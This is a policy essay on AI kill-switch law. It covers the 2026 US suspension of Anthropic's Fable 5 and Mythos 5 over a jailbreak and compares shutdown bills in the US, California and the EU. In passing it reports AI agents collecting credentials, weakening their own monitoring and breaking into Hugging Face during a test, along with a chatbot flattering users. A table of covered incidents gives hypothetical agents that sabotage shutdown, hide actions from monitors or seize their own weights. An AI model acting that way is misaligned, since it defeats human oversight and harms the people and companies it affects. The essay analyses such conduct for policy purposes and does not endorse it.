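Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

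### From a phone call to a shutdown

The order grew out of a test by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud partners. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

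The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, adds that officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about 75 minutes to come to the phone.

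The later times are more certain. They come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Axios, and IsDown's copies of two outage notices, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The times in the notices appear to be in UTC.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
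|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | – |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes with both models still running | – |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon tells its cloud customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
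| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable | About 4 h 40 min |

Access therefore ended somewhere between 8:50 and 10 p.m., perhaps at different times on different services. Switching the models off accounted for only part of the delay. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei read the letter, realised that it meant taking the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. Anthropic was also still arguing that the jailbreak was minor. The published times don't separate these discussions from the shutdown itself, so they show only that Anthropic can withdraw a model within about four hours and 40 minutes of an order it disputes.

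Amazon's notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's, compared with two days for the 2025 repair. The notice records a request to Amazon, but it doesn't show when the last copy stopped.

The shutdown was easy in most respects. Both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and nobody has reported that either model tried to prevent its withdrawal. No one has shown that harm was under way either, so the hours of argument may have done no damage. By contrast, OpenAI's agents went on collecting passwords and keys during a similar delay in July.

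### A ban on foreigners that reached everyone

The letter did not mention American users. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter, explains that Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export them anywhere or to transfer them to a foreign national in the United States, and could face criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

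Two features of export law made the order quick and broad. An "is informed" letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rule-making. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Sharing it with a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would count as an export to France.

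The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A hurried check would still have let many foreign nationals through. As an invented example, if Fable had 200 million users and half were foreign nationals, a check that wrongly admitted 1% of the foreigners would have left a million people with access in breach of the order. Turning the models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that the department deliberately used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models altogether.

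The rule probably does not stretch so far. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, and that the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, which is known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule does not apply to the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

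Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks it fits the model weights best. A control on the weights alone would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem, but it would not have applied to ordinary users. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if existing controls already covered it.

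A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had complied from the first night while disputing the reasons for the order, a sensible choice for a company facing criminal penalties. The episode therefore shows how quickly an order takes effect when the company complies, regardless of how a court might later have ruled on it.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The stop applied only to specific models, but it cut off all of their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that those users could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

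Security companies objected most strongly. They had been using Mythos to find software flaws before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the request by 16 June.

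The order also affected the government's own security teams. According to an official cited in Defense One (2026), the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because they were entitled to use it only through Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the same agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

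Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, who could not easily replace what they had lost. The order showed foreign governments that the United States could cut off AI models used abroad. Fortune (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

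The disruption would probably have been worse a few months later. *Total Recall*, by the business consultancy Forrester, notes that most companies had not yet built the new models into their products in any meaningful way. The case is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

### Whether the flaw justified a recall

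The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any faults. It said it had not seen a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anthropic argued that if a narrow flaw of this kind were grounds for recall, every developer would have to stop releasing new models.

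Anthropic's later tests support that description. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

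David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, made the government's case publicly in a post quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. He described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. If the guardrails fail, people who should never have had Mythos get its hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

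Anthropic showed that what the researchers obtained was harmless, while Sacks worried about what someone else might obtain with the same technique. A technique that works on a minor flaw could also work on a serious one, and tests of weaker models cannot rule that out. But Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger argument about this jailbreak.

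Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessments, and that other agencies had not reviewed the letter because no such review was required.

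Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the decision, and asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a shutdown was justified without answers to both.

### The suspicion of retaliation

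Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) raised the possibility in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order was political retribution for that dispute. Rozenshtein wrote that, from Anthropic's perspective, the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

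Officials gave security reasons throughout. One told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and Sacks presented the controls as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials also objected that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

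Soon afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, which is some evidence that the order against Anthropic wasn't simply revenge. But officials had sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution rather than a request. I think their worry was probably real, and that they were quicker to coerce Anthropic because they distrusted it.

### Eighteen days to restore it

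Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by the Tuesday. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency found the company's first changes inadequate. The two models then came back on different terms:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Allowed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees | Still restricted |
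| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion | Available worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud partners to follow |

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the department was approving its users one organisation at a time. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and the government did not explain how it had vetted them. A company can check whether a customer is on a list even if it cannot check the nationality of millions of people. If officials had prepared such a list beforehand, they could have withdrawn Fable on 12 June and left Mythos with the defenders who were using it.

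For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why a worldwide withdrawal was necessary.

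Restoring Fable took roughly a hundred times as long as stopping it. Engineers needed some of that time, but nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do before the government would allow the model back. The letter of 30 June also left unclear when the government might stop the model again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and gave Anthropic no right of appeal.

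## Laws that require a kill switch or let officials use one

The Commerce Department relied on an export law in June because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down AI models. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed several such laws. These laws can require a company to be able to stop its model and can let officials order it to do so, but Feldgoise and colleagues note that only some of the proposals give officials that power.

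If a law requires a kill switch but doesn't let officials order its use, the decision stays with the company, which loses money whenever it uses the switch. Officials who can order a shutdown may find that the company has no quick way to carry it out unless the law also requires a switch. The power to order a shutdown is the riskier of the two measures, because an official who misused it could do great damage, while building a switch for a hosted model costs a large developer little.

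### SB 1047 and "full shutdown"

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

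The duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Open-weight developers had objected that they could not stop a copy on somebody else's computer, and Wiener made clear that they would not have to. This limit made compliance possible, but a developer could have carried out a full shutdown in the legal sense while thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

SB 1047 set no time limit for a shutdown beyond "promptly". No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, though the state's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court for an injunction. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, which helps shorten the decision stage.

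Leading AI companies protested. Gamecytus' *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta among those the bill would have affected. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

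### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a kill switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

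The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. If a chip-hour cost $2, that would be 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 104 days. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to others through an API or a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it.

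If each model counts as a separate technology, the revenue test would exclude new models, because they earned nothing in the year before their release. In that case, the bill could not have covered Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, before January 2027, however many people used it. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it might avoid this problem by treating all of a company's frontier models as one technology, but it would be safer for Congress to change the wording.

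A developer that only publishes its weights would probably fall outside the bill, because people who download a file are not using an API or a hosted service. A cloud company that sells access to the same weights could be covered if it earned enough. CISA would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but developers still couldn't stop copies they don't control.

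### Four abilities

CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference;
2. end users' access;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
4. shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. The fourth ability might include removing the weights from memory or ending further training. All four abilities cover the model and the accounts that use it, but not the credentials an agent holds or the programs it has left running. A company could therefore have all four and still fail to stop everything an agent had started.

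CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, which the bill calls a "deployment-corrections framework". The name matches the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper, and much of the framework matches the paper's content. The measures range from slowing the model's output to disabling a single capability to shutting the model down completely. They also include moving customers' essential operations to a backup or an earlier version. Because CISA would only have to consider these measures, it could require an off switch without a fallback, which would leave a hospital that relied on the model without a replacement during a shutdown.

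The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore need a working switch three months before CISA publishes those standards.

The text sets no time limit for stopping a system and requires no drills. It also doesn't say who should hold the keys, so a company could comply just as easily by letting one administrator stop and restart everything as by dividing that authority among five people. Leaving the choice of cryptography to the rules is sensible because a statute is hard to update, but Congress could tell CISA to set a time limit without choosing the number itself. An inspector could then test whether the company met it.

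### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

| Covered incident | Harm required | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | None | An agent disables the program that is about to stop it |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | An agent wrecks a hospital network |
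| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | None | An agent deletes the log of what it did |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | None | An agent gains access to its own weights without permission |

Three of the four kinds of incident covered by the bill require no harm. The power is therefore much broader than Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* suggests, which describes it as applying to deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring during coding jobs in October would probably qualify. This breadth makes sense because an official who had to wait for ten deaths would usually act too late. But "pursues an unintended goal" could also describe a chatbot that flatters users because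 training rewarded flattery, as GPT-4o did in 2025. The main protection against an overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

In other ways the definition is too narrow. An incident must already have happened, so the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to copy its weights to an outside server. Evidence of a "credible risk" matters only to the graduated measures that CISA must consider for its rules.

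The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need some such exclusion because they provoke bad behaviour to study it. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would reach an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company. However, the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and it might not cover an unreleased model, which earns no revenue. Congress could fix these problems by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

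The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the summer's break-in and the June order, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". On a strict reading, the bill might not have applied to either. Officials restricted the Claude models because of what foreign users might do with them, and a jailbreak that has caused no harm is hard to fit into any of the four kinds of incident.

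### The emergency order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order can require any of the four abilities or another proportionate measure. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance with an audit, an inspection or data from the system, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

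The company must take those follow-up steps "as soon as practicable". The text before the US House of Representatives sets no deadline for the stop itself, so the Secretary would have to set one in each order. Without a deadline, a company could spend hours arguing about the evidence, as Anthropic did in June, and later say it had acted promptly.

The duty to preserve the weights would rule out deleting the keys in a panic, but CISA's rules would need to mention the keys explicitly, because a company that kept the encrypted file and destroyed the only key would nominally have preserved the weights but could not recover them.

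A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but petitioning does not suspend the order. The Secretary, again acting through CISA, then has five days to decide, and if there is no decision by then, the petition counts as denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If it petitioned at the last moment and CISA used all five days, a mistaken shutdown would last a week before the agency had to answer. At the invented figure of $2 million an hour used earlier for an outage, that week would cost $336 million.

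The order should still stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise any company could delay a stop by filing a petition. A more serious problem is that the order has no expiry date and the bill sets no conditions for a restart. Anthropic faced the same problem in June, when it had to negotiate with the department that had restricted its models over the terms for restoring them.

### Fines and a 30-day excuse

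A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. The $20 million fine would be almost 15 times the daily revenue from a model that earns $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but about 15% of the daily revenue from one that earns $50 billion a year ($137 million a day). Above $7.3 billion a year, a company would collect more each day than the maximum fine.

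CISA could impose fines only after notice and a hearing, so in an emergency a court order would probably matter more than fines. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek an order, and executives who disobeyed it could be held in contempt.

Another clause could weaken the whole bill by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would let a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault escape any fine by repairing the switch within that period. The clause makes sense for late paperwork or a brief fault found in a drill. It should not cover a failure to carry out an emergency order, or companies will have little reason to look for faults beforehand.

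According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu has urged Congress since August to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, Lieu will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which proposals could become law.

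### The Emergency Button and FRONTIER bills

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. Reports give different dates for the bill because it has two versions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce the Senate version on 16 September. Kennedy asked the Senate that day to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced the House version on 24 September, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues list kill-switch proposals with a link to Senate bill 5417, which is probably Kennedy's.

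Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Because one senator was enough to block the request, its failure is little evidence of how the Senate would vote. The answer to Paul's question depends on the coverage thresholds. Under Lieu's bill, the duty would fall on a few large companies and not on doctors, though a shutdown could still leave a doctor's software without a model.

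The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, mainly covers audits and safety assessments but also includes a shutdown power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed such an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, the same day as Lieu's. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, dates it to June, probably because the sponsors published an earlier draft then.

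This power avoids two of the problems in Lieu's bill, because the Secretary of Commerce could act before an incident and stop a company's internal tests. An order on 27 June could have stopped OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but only if someone had told the department about the agents. OpenAI's own leaders did not understand the danger then.

### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the subject after the summer's incidents with an executive order on 18 September 2026, which asked for recommendations on independent oversight and on a kill switch for frontier models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state's Government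 Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and Newsom presented it on 18 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the report's publication date as 16 November.

The report recommends both a duty and a power. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. This is stricter than Lieu's requirement to maintain a technical capability, because a company can't demonstrate a switch that exists only in a policy document. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the companies' plans for containing a dangerous model would have to be verified.

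The report also proposes that the state license the outside auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories they assess. An auditor assigned by the state could more easily run a surprise drill and report that the switch had failed.

The power to order a stop would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. UA.News describes the conditions:

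- Officials need compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that people are in serious danger of losing control of the model.
- The order takes effect at once, but the developer can ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and must lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services investigates afterwards and updates its guidance.

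Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. That is still too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend, but officials might hear about a longer one while it was still happening.

These are recommendations, and California has no such shutdown power today. State legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would most likely decide whether to sign them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That could also block the audits and the 48-hour rule, but it is less clear whether it would block a shutdown order. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but has not yet published the wording.

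### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, both requires a stop mechanism and gives officials a power to intervene, but the two provisions apply to different things. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. A hiring program built on a frontier model must therefore let the person using it stop that program, but Article 14 does not require the model's developer to be able to stop the model everywhere.

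The reference to a safe state is an advantage over the American bills for systems that may be unsafe to halt abruptly, such as power-station controls. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, including a frontier model, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since 2 August 2026. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of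 fines at Lieu's maximum daily rate.

Article 93 seems better suited to a lasting dispute than to an emergency, because the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and the article sets no deadline for withdrawal. National authorities, which supervise high-risk systems, can require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall one within a period they choose, of up to 15 working days. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may have the same gap that would have kept the Hugging Face incident outside Lieu's bill.

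The measures differ most in what an official would have to show:

| Measure | Company must be able to stop it | Who can order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Nobody directly; a court on request | After the attorney general sues | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
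| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | Nobody; the company decides | – | Introduced in the House; quick passage blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and assessments instead | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| California's recommendations | Yes, and must demonstrate it | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Awaiting legislation |
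| EU AI Act | High-risk systems only | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Where necessary and appropriate | Law; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

### Whether officials should have the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Under the proposals, Homeland Security, Commerce and California could all have authority over the same model, each applying a different test, and Commerce would keep the export powers it used in June. Any one of them could stop the model alone. To illustrate with an invented figure, if four authorities each had an independent 5% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. A company could also satisfy one regulator and still be kept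 offline by another. Congress could reduce the confusion by choosing one department and requiring it to use the new law, not export controls, when the aim is to shut a model down.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any mandatory switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is largely right, because Lieu's bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If that period had started for OpenAI on 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, three weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. In fast incidents, a company's own ability to stop its systems matters far more than anything officials can do.

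An official is more useful when the company knows about the danger and doesn't want to stop. In the earlier example, an hour's pause was worthwhile for the public at a 1% chance of a real emergency, but a developer that bore only part of the harm would wait until the chance reached 20%. California's proposal targets companies that refuse to act, but it requires compelling evidence, so officials could seldom step in when the chance was between 1% and 20%. They could overrule a company that ignored strong evidence, but would have to leave most doubtful cases to the company's judgement. A lower standard of proof would cover more of those cases, but would also make it easier to shut down a company for other reasons.

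Thierer's most serious objection is that officials could abuse a mandated switch. He calls such a switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and also cites the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of similar fears. The suspicions about the June order show that the risk is real. But rejecting the new bills would not remove it, because the government has already used a vaguer law with no right of appeal. A statute that required evidence, a proportionate response and court review could leave companies better protected than they are now.

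Lieu's bill offers only some of that protection. The department that issues an order also hears the first appeal, and the order can continue indefinitely. It would help if the order lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it. In a real emergency, three days should be enough to assemble evidence for a court, and a department acting from spite would soon have to explain itself to someone outside the administration. The judge would need to see secret evidence and get technical advice, which courts can arrange but rarely do this quickly.

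DW raises the opposite concern, that even with the Kill Switch Act the government would depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. It would, because the company's engineers carry out the order. This makes a stop slower, but it also means officials have to put the order in writing, which the company can then challenge. If officials had their own button, they could shut down a model without telling anyone why.

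Thierer's other objections apply to the duty to have a kill switch as well as to officials' power to use one. One is that a legal minimum creates "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to do better. Newsom had a similar worry in 2024. The criticism is fair if a company can meet the duty on paper, but much weaker if it must pass a timed test by an independent auditor. OpenAI built its 35-second system for research jobs without any legal requirement, and a law requiring a stop within an hour would give it no reason to dismantle that system. But such a law might make an hour look acceptable to a slower competitor.

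Thierer also argues that American companies could lose ground because American law does not govern Chinese systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, claims the reverse in a statement on Lieu's website, saying that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that others can't. Neither offers figures. The switch itself should cost little for companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a single technology, and it is unlikely to decide who leads the field. An official's power to use it gives foreign customers a better reason to leave, because they can lose a model overnight through a dispute in Washington, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

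The case for requiring a tested kill switch is therefore much stronger than the case for any current version of official power to use one. Polling also suggests the requirement is more popular. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems, though those voters may not support giving a cabinet secretary control over it.

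### Legal obstacles to stopping

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined 1,213 incidents and found that most lacked a usable stop, usually for legal reasons. Incident collections overstate the share of dangerous systems that nobody can stop, because a stop that works early may leave no incident to record. This bias matters less when comparing the causes of those failures, and that comparison suggests that a law requiring only better equipment would miss much of the problem.

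An engineer on night duty at an AI company may hesitate to use a working kill switch because customers could sue for breach of contract and the company could fire the engineer for a costly false alarm. Lieu's bill does not protect employees or companies that stop a model in good faith without an order. California's report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, but that would cover reporting a danger, not interrupting a service. Protecting people who stop a model on reasonable grounds would cost the government almost nothing and would apply from the start of an emergency, before any official knew about it.

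Contracts can remove part of the obstacle without new legislation. TechTarget reports that some businesses already include terms resembling a kill switch in their agreements with AI vendors. Those terms could also provide that an emergency stop is not a breach and specify who may order one outside business hours.

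## Pausing frontier AI across companies and countries

Even a well-designed shutdown law stops only the companies it covers, while their competitors can keep training new models and take their customers. A global pause is a coordinated halt or slowdown of frontier AI development across companies and countries. It has to bind competitors and cover training as well as use. It also has to be verifiable, because a company that suspects others of continuing secretly has little reason to stop. OpenAI can cut off a research job in 35 seconds, but a pause might last months, which leaves plenty of time to cheat.

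Any plan for a pause has to settle six matters:

| Part | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the pause? | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities |
| Decision-maker | Who declares that this has happened? | An auditor that all the companies have hired |
| Scope | Which work stops? | Training above a certain size |
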